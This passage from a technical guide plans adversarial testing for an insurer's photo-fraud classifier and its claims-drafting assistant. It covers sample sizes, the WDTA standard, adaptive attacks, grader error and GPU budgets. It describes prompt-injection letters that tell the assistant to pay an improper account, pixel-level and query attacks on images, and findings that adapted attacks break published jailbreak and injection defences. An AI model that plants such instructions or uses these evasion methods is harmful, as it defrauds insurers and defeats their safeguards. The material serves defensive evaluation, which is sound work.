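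All variants of a scenario have to go on the same side of the split, because having variants on both sides would give away the answers. Qiu's first attempt separated templates within each level of difficulty, but templates at different levels came from the same original questions. Between 28 and 37 of the pilot's questions reappeared in the part meant for checking.

A second sealed set is worth preparing if the insurer expects to test again. Developers will want to see the letters that got through, and a retest on those letters mostly shows whether the system now catches those particular letters.

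### The Academy's minimum sizes

Planners can use a number from a published standard instead of calculating one. The World Digital Technology Academy's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) requires at least 1,000 test items. These include 450 random attacks (ordinary questions that software has varied and multiplied) and 450 "blind-box" attacks, which use known tricks without access to the model. The standard asks for at least 100 attacks adapted to the model's answers, and another 100 built from its parameters if the testers have them.

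WDTA also gives the minimum number of test cases for each attack success rate, from 643 at 10% to 7,069 at 1%. It states a relative error of at most 20% at 95% confidence, for which the usual formula gives larger numbers. At a rate of 10%, a 20% relative error is a margin of 2 percentage points, and the formula gives 3.8416 × 0.09/0.0004, or 865 cases. At 1%, it gives about 9,500.

The published sizes fit the formula almost exactly if 1.69 replaces 1.96. That value corresponds to about 91% confidence, so a planner who needs 95% would need to multiply the published sizes by about 1.35. The 1.69 may be a typo that swapped the last two digits of 1.96, but the standard doesn't give the value it used.

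The overall minimum of 1,000 test cases doesn't always satisfy the standard's rule. For 1,000 cases at an attack success rate of 1%, WDTA's table gives a margin of error of 0.53 percentage points, which is a relative error of 53%. Even with the factor of 1.69, the relative error for 1,000 cases stays within 20% only when the attack success rate is above about 6.7%. For the 100 adapted attacks, the margin is about 6 percentage points at a rate of 10%.

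Test cases are also related when hundreds of them are variants of a few questions. If the 450 random attacks were 10 variants each of 45 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same question, they would provide about as much information as 82 independent cases.

A fixed relative error also requires the most test cases when the system is safest. An assistant that fails 1% of the time is far below the insurer's 5% limit, and the testers can establish this with a few hundred cases. They would need thousands only to distinguish 1.0% from 1.2%.

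Version 1.0, from April 2024, appears to be the only edition of this standard. In July 2025, WDTA (2025) announced another standard in the same series, for testing the security of single AI agents while they run.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets no minimum. It tells evaluators to choose the number of items by power analysis where possible, run several trials of each item, and report the uncertainty. Its guidance does not cover attempts to break a system's safeguards, and it builds on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with a comment period ending 31 March 2026. A power analysis suits the insurer better than a fixed number because the insurer's pass marks range from 2% to 10%. But a team can make almost any sample look sufficient by assuming a large difference or uncorrelated cases, so the plan should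 state what it assumes about both. A fixed number, such as the Academy's 1,000 items, has the advantage that a buyer can check it without statistics.

### Attackers do not sample at random

These intervals extend a result from the cases tested to the larger population that the testers randomly sampled. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions it hasn't been asked. The second is less certain, and two models may differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

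Honest photos come from a real wider population, the year's claims, and honest customers don't choose their photos to defeat the classifier. An interval for the false alarm rate therefore gives a plausible range for next year's rate, as long as next year's claims resemble this year's.

If none of the 300 injected letters succeeds, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that letters written by the testers' procedure succeed at most about 1% of the time. That limit doesn't apply to letters a fraudster writes in some other way, and he needs only one wording that works. If one wording in 500 works, a test of 300 randomly chosen letters has a 55% chance of missing every such wording. A fraudster who tries 1,500 on a similar model at home has a 95% chance of finding one, and if it also works on the insurer's assistant, he can use it in every claim. Testing another 1,000 letters from the same procedure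 would lower the 1% figure, but it wouldn't cover a trick that the procedure never produces.

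## Building the adversarial set

The plan has to describe how many cases the adversarial set holds and how the testers build it. They start from the threat model and choose base cases that the system handles correctly. They then choose attack families, set the attack budget and generate the adversarial cases. Finally, they check that each case is still a valid test and record its version.

四川省网络空间安全协会 lists eight steps for a white-box test and six for a black-box test. In both, the assessors construct an adversarial example and then immediately run the model on it. Neither list includes a step for setting the budget or for checking that the example still shows what it is meant to show, and omitting either step can change the result a great deal.

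### Base cases and attack families

A base case is the input before anyone attacks it. If the classifier already misses an altered photo, attacking it shows nothing, because the photo would have got through anyway. So the testers should attack only photos that the classifier catches, but they still have to count the ones it misses. *Evaluation Metrics*, the HEART library's guide to measuring attacks on image models, defines robust performance over all samples after the attack and adversarial performance over only those the model got right beforehand.

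Suppose the classifier catches 940 of 1,000 altered photos, and an attack gets 47 of those 940 through. The attack success rate is 5%. But with the 60 photos the classifier had already missed, 107 of the 1,000 now get through, which is 10.7% and above the insurer's limit of 10%. The attack success rate is better for comparing attacks, but the pass mark should use the share of all altered photos that get through, because the insurer loses money on each of them, with or without an attack.

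The threat model also narrows the choice of attacks. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, groups attacks by whether the tester has full knowledge of the model or none. Many full-knowledge attacks use the gradient, which measures how the model's output changes with a small change in each pixel. Some zero-knowledge attacks need the model's confidence scores, while others, such as the boundary attack, need only its final decision. The insurer's claimant sees only whether the insurer queries his claim, so testers imitating him can't use attacks that need confidence scores.

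Vassilev and colleagues treat attacks transferred from a substitute model to the real one separately from white-box and black-box evasion. The plan should do the same, because transfer attacks need hardly any submissions to the real model. The testers should pick at least one family of attacks for each route that the threat model allows, including the crude routes.

### Two kinds of altered photo

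Take a photo in which a claimant has painted a dent onto a car door, and which the classifier flags. A digital photo stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. For the first kind of case, the testers may change each number by at most 8:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8 for every value i,

where x is the original photo and x′ the attacked one. With the classifier's parameters, they calculate the gradient and move every value a small step in the direction that lowers the suspicion score. They return any value that has moved too far to the limit, then repeat this perhaps 100 times. Finally, they save the photo as an ordinary file and send it through the staging portal, because compression and shrinking can erase such small changes.

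Although no fraudster would respect a limit of 8, setting one lets another team repeat the test exactly. It also lets the testers vary the limit, running the test at 2, 4, 8 and 16, and plot the success rate against the size of the change. HEART library recommends reporting results as a function of attack effort in this way.

The second kind of case is an edit that a claimant could plausibly make, such as cropping the photo, changing its brightness, or printing it and photographing the print. The plan lists the permitted edits and a range for each, for example a crop of up to 15%. The testers may prepare as many versions as they like on a substitute model, but, like the claimant, they get only three submissions to the insurer's classifier. These cases are closer to the real risk, but they are harder to repeat because two people photographing the same print will produce different pictures.

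Both kinds need a validity check. The damage still has to look real to a loss adjuster, and the photo still has to contain the alteration. If a crop removes the painted dent, the photo no longer shows faked damage and the classifier is right to pass it. The adjusters should see the attacked photos mixed with genuine ones, without knowing which ones got past the classifier.

Suppose 45 of 300 edited photos get through, or 15%. The adjusters reject 60 of the 300 as unconvincing, including 30 of the 45, because the strongest edits often spoil the picture. That leaves 15 successes in 240 valid photos, or 6.3%, which changes the result from a clear failure to a possible pass. If the adjusters had checked only the 45 successes and counted the rejects as failed attacks, the rate would have been 5%. The testers should retry the 60 rejected photos with milder edits, because a claimant would do the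 same.

### Letters that carry instructions

For letters, the base case is an ordinary claim that the assistant handles correctly on several runs. The testers add an instruction to draft a payment that nobody owes. They can vary the instruction's language, its stated reason, and where it appears (in the letter, a scanned invoice or an older letter in the retrieval store).

Such a letter is a valid test only if the instruction reaches the assistant, so the testers check the text-recognition service's output and whether the end of the letter was cut off. The requested payment also has to be improper. If the instruction asks for €800 that the policy covers anyway, an assistant that drafts an €800 payment has acted correctly.

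Published test sets surprisingly often include prompts that a model has no clear reason to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had used as requests a language model should refuse. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported its highest attack success rate, over 80%, in that category.

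Testers also may not know in advance what the right draft would be, which ETSI calls the test oracle problem. One remedy in its report is to test a relation between two outputs. For the insurer, a letter should lead to the same payment with and without the planted instruction. The testers should also run the clean letter several times. If the assistant drafts a wrong payment for 2% of clean letters, an attack success rate of 3% is mostly ordinary error.

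Each case then gets an entry in the set, such as:

> Letter 84, version 2, is based on burst-pipe claim 31, which the assistant handled correctly in 5 of 5 runs. The scanned invoice contains an instruction to pay €2,400 to an account not on the policy, and the text-recognition service returned the whole instruction. The budget is 5 copies. A claims clerk confirmed on 4 May, before the run, that the payment would be improper. The letter was written against assistant version 5.

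For attacks that software generates, the entry also needs the program's version, its settings and the random seed, a number that lets someone reproduce the program's random choices. The Sichuan standard requires a versioned library of attack cases, to which owners should add new attacks as they learn of them. New cases should go into a new version of the library. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether a rise in next year's attack success rate came from harder letters.

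### Fixed sets and adapted attacks

If the testers send the same 300 letters to every version of the assistant, they can see whether an update helped. But once the developers have seen those letters, a good result may show only that the assistant has been tuned to them. In an adapted attack, the testers find out how the defence works and change the attack until it gets through or the budget runs out. That shows what a determined attacker could do, but it makes versions harder to compare, because the testers may have been luckier or more inventive the second time.

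*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences. It cites Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), among others. A defence could, for example, make the gradient useless without removing the classifier's mistakes, so a standard gradient attack would fail but a slightly different one would succeed. The most effective method for images was to have a person study the defence and write a program to break it.

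Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in the testing of language models. They took 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work (gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers) and adapted it to the defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the prompt injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario they attempted. The researchers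 checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient grading doesn't explain these rates.

These figures are not estimates of what the insurer's claimants would achieve. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker large amounts of computing power, and in some attacks the model's parameters, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. A claimant with five letters and no view of the drafts is a much weaker attacker, but he could copy wording published by someone with more time. The case for using adapted attacks at the insurer depends on how likely such copying is, and with payments at stake it seems likely enough to plan for.

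The insurer can use both, with the fixed set showing whether a new version is worse than the old one. For the pass mark, the testers adapt their letters to the assistant's actual filters, then test the most successful wording on the held-back claims. They should report how much work they put into the search, because an attack that still fails after a week of adaptation is stronger evidence that the assistant is secure than one that fails after a day.

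### Counting attempts

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 4.9% for 5 attempts and 63% for 100, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from published research in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The researchers had sampled 392 answers to each prompt for the first attack and picked the one most likely to count as a success, but had generated only one answer for the second. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so you can't tell from the two scores which attack is better.

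Repeating a prompt can produce a success rate close to that of a specialised attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts described above to one model without any attack, sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting, and counted a prompt as successful if any of its answers succeeded. By this measure, 83% of the prompts succeeded. The best specialised attack in the earlier study scored 88%, though with a different grader. The insurer's plan should therefore include a baseline in which testers send a plainly worded instruction as many times as the adapted one.

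Attempts are rarely independent, because some letters are simply better than others. The average chance per attempt is 1% in every row below:

| How the chance varies between letters | Success within 5 attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every letter works 1% of the time | 4.9% | 63% |
| One letter in ten works 10% of the time; the rest never work | 4.1% | 10% |
| One letter in a hundred always works; the rest never work | 1% | 1% |

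The table assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same letter. If he learns from each failure and changes the wording, his chances can rise faster than in the first row. If the portal blocks him after two suspicious letters, his chances stop rising. The simplest way to account for these differences is to measure success within the budget directly, as the insurer does in its pass mark for letters, with five copies per claim.

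For a much larger budget, direct measurement gets expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate it from fewer attempts. They assume that the chance of success varies between cases according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One such curve with an average of 1% (parameters 0.1 and 9.9) gives about 22% after 100 attempts. To extrapolate from n attempts to N, they use

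success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α,

where α is the curve's first parameter, fitted to the number of successes in each case. A small α means that many cases are almost immune, so success grows slowly. If 40% of cases succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.1, the formula predicts 52% within 1,000.

Using 100 attempts per case, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by about 12 points. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. One was more successful against GPT-4.1-mini on a single attempt, but the other had overtaken it by the 15th. The prediction holds only for the same kind of cases, attack and grader, and for an attacker who doesn't learn from earlier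 attempts.

The plan also has to define whether one successful attempt is enough to count a case as broken. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a case as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. A letter that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. The insurer should count any success, because a claimant needs only one payment.

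### When the grader makes mistakes

Software can decide most of the insurer's cases by comparing the account and amount in the draft with the claim file. Testers often use a second language model for questions that need judgment, such as whether a reply reveals something about another customer. This grader can miss successful attacks or label failed ones as successful. Its sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it labels correctly.

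Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the specificity is 95% and 5% of attacks really succeed. The grader will report

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%.

More than half of the reported successes are false. An assistant that never failed would still score 5%, so this grader could fail a perfect system. The errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If five attempts per claim all fail and the grader's errors are independent, it would report at least one success in 23% of claims (1 − 0.95⁵).

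Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the reported rate with a formula that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 5%. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the grader is better than guessing. The testers must estimate both from human-labelled outputs, and the grader must make errors at the same rates on those outputs as in the real test. The share of successful attacks can differ between the two sets, so the testers can add extra successes to the labelled set.

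When successes are rare, small errors in the specificity greatly change the estimated success rate. A reported rate of 9.25% corresponds to a true rate of 7.2% if the specificity is 97%, but only 2.7% if it is 93%. The insurer's limit of 5% lies between these two estimates. By the usual formula, the testers would need about 460 hand-labelled failures to know the specificity to within 2 percentage points.

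With that much labelling, the insurer may not need the automatic grader for its final count. In this example, clerks who graded randomly chosen test drafts directly would get a margin of error about a sixth smaller than if they used the same number of labels to correct the grader, even if the grader could read unlimited drafts. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on a public set of human preferences and found direct human grading more precise than any of them for the same number of labels. On an easier set, one grader did better than direct grading. Automatic graders are more useful during the search for a good attack, when there may be thousands of outputs and a wrong verdict only wastes time.

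The requirement that the error rates stay the same is hard to meet because attacks change the outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in writing style alone could raise the share of harmful outputs that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some graders missed every harmful output written to deceive them. An instruction in a claim letter could likewise pass into the draft and then to the grader, which is another reason to give the grader only the account and the amount where possible.

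*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels on attacked outputs. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders were on average only slightly better than a coin toss. They would probably do better on a normal mix, because the human labels covered only outputs that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. People judged 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmless, or 78% by the paper's counts, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Such false alarms most inflate the measured success of attacks that generate thousands of answers, because an attack counts as successful if the grader wrongly flags just one.

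The correction can also mislead when the insurer compares two versions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, so it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Correcting both with the same sensitivity and specificity doesn't solve this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction multiplies any mismatch by 1/J, so at a J of 0.2, an error of 1 point becomes 5.

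In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When J differs this much, applying the same correction to both models can produce a confident result that favours the wrong one, as it did in that study. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave worse results than no correction. The insurer therefore needs a labelled sample from each version of the assistant, and should treat a low J as a reason to grade by hand.

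The grader's version also needs to stay fixed during the test. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a grader's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its prompt and on the model behind it. If somebody improves the grader's prompt partway through, the testers have to regrade the earlier outputs.

### Harmless look-alikes

An assistant that refuses every letter fails the insurer's limits on ordinary cases, but one that refuses only a certain kind of letter can pass. Suppose 4% of ordinary letters give new bank details, and the developers add a filter that rejects every letter with bank details in it. The filter stops nearly all the injected letters. If the assistant handles everything else correctly, it still gets 96% of ordinary letters right, which meets the 95% pass mark even though no customer who has changed banks can get paid.

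The adversarial set therefore needs harmless cases that resemble attacks but should be handled normally. A customer might write, "Please ignore my last letter, the damage was to the left door." Another might ask the insurer to pay the garage directly, or enclose a fraudulent e-mail that she received and wants to report. For each case, the testers write down the correct handling in advance, which is sometimes to pass the letter to a clerk. Every claim letter asks for money, so the assistant can't ignore all requests. It has to distinguish requests that the policy allows from instructions to bypass the policy.

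For photos, the testers can make the same edits to genuine photos as to forged ones. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of cropped and recompressed forgeries, but also 40% of genuine photos with the same edits. It is then partly detecting the edits, which many honest customers make when they hide a number plate or send a picture through a messaging app. If 4% of genuine photos have these edits, the resulting false alarms affect 1.6% of all genuine photos, which is most of the 2% that the insurer allows.

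Look-alikes are harder than ordinary cases, so testers should keep them out of the ordinary test set and give them their own sample size and pass mark, perhaps 90% correct. They work best in pairs. For example, one letter asks for payment to the garage named on the repair invoice, and the other asks for payment to a stranger. An assistant that pays both or refuses both has missed the difference in payee, which should decide the answer. Claims clerks are good candidates to write these pairs because they know what odd but honest requests customers make.

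## Fitting the tests to the available compute and time

The tests planned so far may not all fit into 10 days on four GPUs. To find out, the planner works out the cost of each attack and adds up the results:

GPU-hours = cases × attempts per case × seconds per attempt × GPUs that one attempt occupies / 3,600.

An attempt is one gradient step or one query for an attack on photos, and a complete run from letter to draft for the assistant. All the attempts together have to fit within the insurer's 768 GPU-hours, the suppliers' limits on calls per minute and the number of days in the schedule. Extra chips may not help with the call limits or the schedule.

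### Measuring the cost of one attempt

The planner can choose the number of cases and attempts but has to measure how long they take. To judge a photo, the computer runs the model once from input to output, which is called a forward pass. To get the gradient, it then has to work back from the output to every pixel. This backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so a classifier that judges a photo in 10 milliseconds (ms) needs about 30 ms for one gradient step.

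Some attacks need more passes than that. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that many attacks restart from several points or tune their own settings along the way, so two attacks with the same number of steps can use very different numbers of passes. Their benchmark puts a counter around the model to track forward and backward passes, stops the attack at a fixed limit, and keeps the best altered image found by then. The insurer's testers could use a similar counter to enforce an attack budget.

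A pilot, a small trial before the main test, also shows whether an attack runs at all. Cinà and colleagues found errors in published attack code, including some that kept attacks from finishing properly. AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), wouldn't run unchanged on the insurer's classifier. One of its formulas uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, but the classifier has only two classes.

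For the assistant, the testers might run 20 scenarios five times each. Suppose 90 of these 100 runs take 40 seconds and 10 take 240 seconds, because some letters lead to very long answers. The median is 40 seconds but the mean is 60, and the testers have to use the mean for the budget. For 40,000 runs, that comes to 667 GPU-hours, while the median would give only 444.

Because run times vary so much, the mean estimated from 100 runs could be off by about 12 seconds either way, or 20%, so the 667 hours could be anywhere from about 535 to 800. The testers should decide in advance what they will cut if runs are slower than expected, and recalculate the total after the first day of the main test.

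The pilot should also measure how many letters the model server can process at once. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, ran three models on two sets of about 2,000 questions each. Larger batches shortened every run, in one case from 53 minutes to 12 and in another only from 73 to 56, and changed accuracy by at most 0.35 percentage points. An adaptive attack has to wait for one result before writing the next letter, but the server can work on several scenarios at once. The figure of 60 seconds per run used below assumes such batching.

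A GPU-hour also means little until the plan names the chip. 四川省网络空间安全协会 gives three example setups in a non-binding annex:

| Setup | Processors | Memory and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Intel Xeon, with 2–4 NVIDIA A10, A30 or A40 GPUs, or 1–2 A100s | At least 256 GB of memory and 10 TB of fast storage |
| Enhanced | Intel Xeon, with 4–8 A100s | At least 512 GB of memory and 10 TB of fast storage |
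| Cloud | Alibaba Cloud's GN7 series | Not specified |

Assessors may choose whichever setup suits their circumstances. The association doesn't link the setups to its four security levels, or say how many cases or hours each setup should support. The insurer's four GPUs would count as basic if they were A10s and as enhanced if they were A100s. A model with 13 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 26 GB for its weights alone, and an A10 has 24 GB. Each run would therefore occupy two A10s, which would at least double the GPU-hours unless the runs became faster.

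### The insurer's 768 hours

The first version of the insurer's budget looks like this:

| Test | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on photos | 1,000 photos × 500 steps × 30 ms | 4.2 |
| Query attack on photos | 1,000 photos × 5,000 queries × 10 ms | 13.9 |
| Fixed set of injected letters | 300 scenarios × 10 runs × 60 seconds | 50 |
| Adaptive attack on the assistant | 300 scenarios × 200 attempts × 60 seconds | 1,000 |

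The 500 steps are five starts of 100 steps each. AutoAttack also includes a query attack that can use up to 5,000 queries. This attack uses confidence scores, so it simulates an attacker with better access than a claimant has.

The tests need 1,068 hours in total, 300 more than the insurer has, and the adaptive attack alone exceeds the budget. Running that attack on 200 scenarios instead of 300 reduces its time to 667 hours and the total to 735, which is within the budget. If the attack succeeds on 10% of scenarios, the margin of error on that rate grows from 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

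The pass mark doesn't depend on that margin, because the testers measure it afterwards by using the most successful wording in 250 held-back claims. But with fewer scenarios they are less likely to find the best wording, so the letter they use in the final test may be weaker than one a fraudster could find.

Of the remaining 33 hours, that final test takes 20.8 for 250 claims with five copies each, running the 630 ordinary letters takes 10.5, and the pilot takes 1.7. That leaves about a quarter of an hour, barely enough to train a copy of the classifier on 1,000 photos.

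The budget therefore leaves no time to retrain the classifier without a suspect data source, which takes 60 hours per source. Each adaptive scenario takes 3.3 hours, so one retraining uses as much time as 18 scenarios. Checking all five suspect sources would reduce the adaptive attack to 110 scenarios and widen its margin of error to 5.6 points. The insurer should use its ranking of risks to decide whether poisoned photos or injected letters are the greater concern.

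### Call limits and calendar days

Four GPUs provide 768 GPU-hours in eight days, and the 192-hour reserve takes up the other two days. If the assistant arrives a day late, the insurer loses 96 GPU-hours, enough for about 29 adaptive scenarios. The testers can start with the photo attacks while they wait, but those need only 18 hours of computing. The clerks' grading hours are a separate limit that adding GPUs doesn't raise.

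The text-recognition supplier's call limit also restricts how fast the attack can run. Suppose each letter has ten pages, the service takes one page per call, and the contract allows 60 calls a minute. The 200 scenarios with 200 attempts each require 40,000 runs and 400,000 calls, which take at least 4.6 days. Four GPUs that each finish one run a minute make only 40 calls a minute, so the GPUs are the bottleneck. Six GPUs would reach the call limit, and a seventh wouldn't speed up the attack. If the contract allowed only 20 calls a minute, the attack would take at least 13.9 days however many GPUs the insurer rented.

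The testers could ask the supplier for a higher limit or save the text of pages that don't change. If only one page differs between attempts, the service needs to read each scenario's other nine pages only once. This cuts the number of calls to 41,800, which would take under 12 hours. The saved text would hide any change the supplier made to the service during the test, but the 50 scans that the testers send every morning should reveal most of them.

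Failed calls use up time too. If 2% of calls time out, about 18% of ten-call runs will have at least one failure (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The test program should retry only the failed call, because restarting the run would waste the GPU time already used.

### Cheap attacks first

AutoAttack counts an attack on an image as successful if any of its four attacks succeeds. When the insurer needs only that combined result, it can run the fastest attack first and use the slower ones only on photos where the earlier attacks failed. If the gradient attack succeeds on 700 of the 1,000 photos, the query attack needs to run on only the other 300, which takes 4.2 hours instead of 13.9. The combined success rate is the same as if every attack had run on every photo.

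The testers can no longer report how well the query attack works by itself, though. If it gets 60 of the 300 remaining photos through, it succeeds on 20% of those photos, while the two attacks together succeed on 76% of all photos. Anyone who reads the 20% as the overall result will badly underestimate the danger. *SIRAJ* (2025), a method for attacking AI agents automatically, avoids this confusion by reporting both the share of all cases that the attack breaks within three attempts and the share it breaks among cases that the agent first refused.

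This saves the most time when the system is weak. If plainly worded instructions work in 10% of the insurer's 300 letter scenarios, the adaptive attack still has to run on the other 270. That takes 900 hours, which is still more than the hours available.

A planner with several attacks to choose from can use pilot results to rank them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most additional cases per unit of compute. It stops when no attack breaks any more cases or when the next one would exceed the compute limit.

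Suppose cropping gets 30 of 100 pilot photos through in 10 minutes, and a query attack gets 45 through in 30 minutes. Cropping should run first because it gets 3 photos through per minute, compared with 1.5 for the query attack. If 25 of the query attack's 45 photos also got through when cropped, the query attack adds only 20 new photos in 30 minutes. A third attack that adds 10 new photos in 5 minutes should then run before the query attack.

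### Stopping a test early

The final test of the assistant doesn't always need all 250 claims. The insurer can accept at most six claims with an improper draft if an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% is to have less than a one in twenty chance of passing. The assistant therefore fails at the seventh such claim, and the insurer can stop testing. With a true rate of 10%, this happens after about 70 claims on average and saves 15 of the 20.8 hours. Stopping early doesn't change the decision, but it makes the estimate of the failure rate rougher and tends to make it slightly too high.

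Stopping early with a pass is riskier, because each additional check gives a weak assistant another chance to pass by luck. The insurer could pass the assistant after 100 claims if none has produced an improper draft, and otherwise continue to 250 claims and allow up to six improper drafts in total. An assistant whose true rate of improper drafts is 5% has a 0.6% chance of passing at 100 claims and a 3.1% chance of meeting the limit at 250, so its total chance of passing is at most 3.7%. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would finish after 100 claims about 61% of the time, which would save 12.5 hours. These figures assume that claims are independent. The insurer has to write the rule into the plan before the first run.

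In the adaptive attack, the testers can stop working on a scenario after its first success. This doesn't change the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, but the testers won't know the number of successes per scenario, which they would need to estimate what happens with 1,000 attempts.

They could also give up on scenarios that look hopeless after 50 attempts and spend the time elsewhere. But an attack might have succeeded on attempt 150 in some of those scenarios, so the reported attack success rate would be only a lower bound on the rate for 200 attempts.

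### Fewer scenarios or fewer attempts

The insurer could have kept all 300 scenarios and made 133 attempts on each, for almost the same total number of attempts as 200 scenarios with 200 attempts each. Testing fewer scenarios makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the testers choose the scenarios at random. Making fewer attempts per scenario makes the assistant look safer, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect this bias. The testers can still accurately report a rate "within 133 attempts", but they can't use it as an estimate of the rate for a longer search.

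Repeated runs of the fixed letters are easier to cut. Running each letter three times instead of ten would free 35 hours, and would increase the margin of error by only about 18% if the letters' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Another way to save compute and time is to run fewer variants of each scenario. If the results of variants of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten variants per scenario to two removes 80% of the runs but only 27% of the effective sample size.

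### Evidence on reduced test sets

Many researchers have tried to replace a large test with a small selection of its cases. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that one evaluation of a single language model on HELM, a broad collection of tests, took 4,200 GPU-hours. That is more than five times the insurer's whole budget.

When El Kady and colleagues cut their question sets to as little as an eighth of their original size, energy use fell almost exactly in proportion. Average scores stayed close to the full result, but scores from individual small sets became less reliable. For one model, the standard deviation of accuracy across five selections was 0.8 points at half size and 2.9 points at the smallest size. The spread was larger at the smallest size in all 18 comparisons. Because the selections overlapped, these figures probably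 understate how much the choice of questions matters.

Some carefully chosen subsets have done much better. *ChartAct* (2026), which tests how well models understand interactive charts, has two versions with 1,440 cases each. Using only 300 cases from each version cut the work by 79%, kept the pilot models in the same order and reproduced their scores to within about 0.2 percentage points. But this check used only the pilot models, so it doesn't show whether the subsets work for new ones.

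Zhang and colleagues studied that problem by comparing 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. When the new models resembled the old ones, a simple method that drew questions at random and used the old models' results to predict the full score reduced the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. When the new models were better than all the old ones, none of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain average. A method the researchers adapted from other fields did, but its advantage was modest.

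The insurer is in a harder position. It is testing a new assistant because the developers claim it is more resistant than its predecessors, and the insurer has results for perhaps two of those. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) used earlier models' other scores to predict a missing one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.11 to 0.21 with one earlier model and 0.04 to 0.10 with the largest number available, which was 64 or 128.

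Even the best predictions are too rough to judge whether a system meets a 5% pass mark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models and found that five benchmarks could predict the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That may be accurate enough to choose which models to examine further, but a four-point error could hide the difference between an assistant that passes easily and one that fails. These studies also measured answers to benchmark questions, and nobody has shown that attack results are equally predictable.

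Choosing a representative set also takes model calls. *Scales++* (2025) gives the total number of calls as km + ℓN, where m is the number of models, k the size of the reduced set, N the size of the full set and ℓ the number of calls needed to analyse each question beforehand. To reduce 300 scenarios to 60 with one call for each analysis, the insurer would make 60 + 300 = 360 calls for its one assistant, compared with 300 for the full set. If all calls cost the same, the method saves money only when the insurer tests two or more models. A random selection suits a single assessment better because it needs no calls to prepare and its margin of error is easy to calculate.

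Testers may also want to run a compressed copy of the model, with its parameters stored in fewer bits. In the experiments by El Kady and colleagues, 4-bit storage lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.05 points in five of six comparisons. It also didn't reliably save time, since one run took 95 minutes instead of 73. With 8-bit storage, accuracy changed by at most 0.75 points, but one run took eight times as long. Unless the insurer uses the compressed copy in its live system, the testers would be testing a different assistant from the one in use.

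### What to cut first

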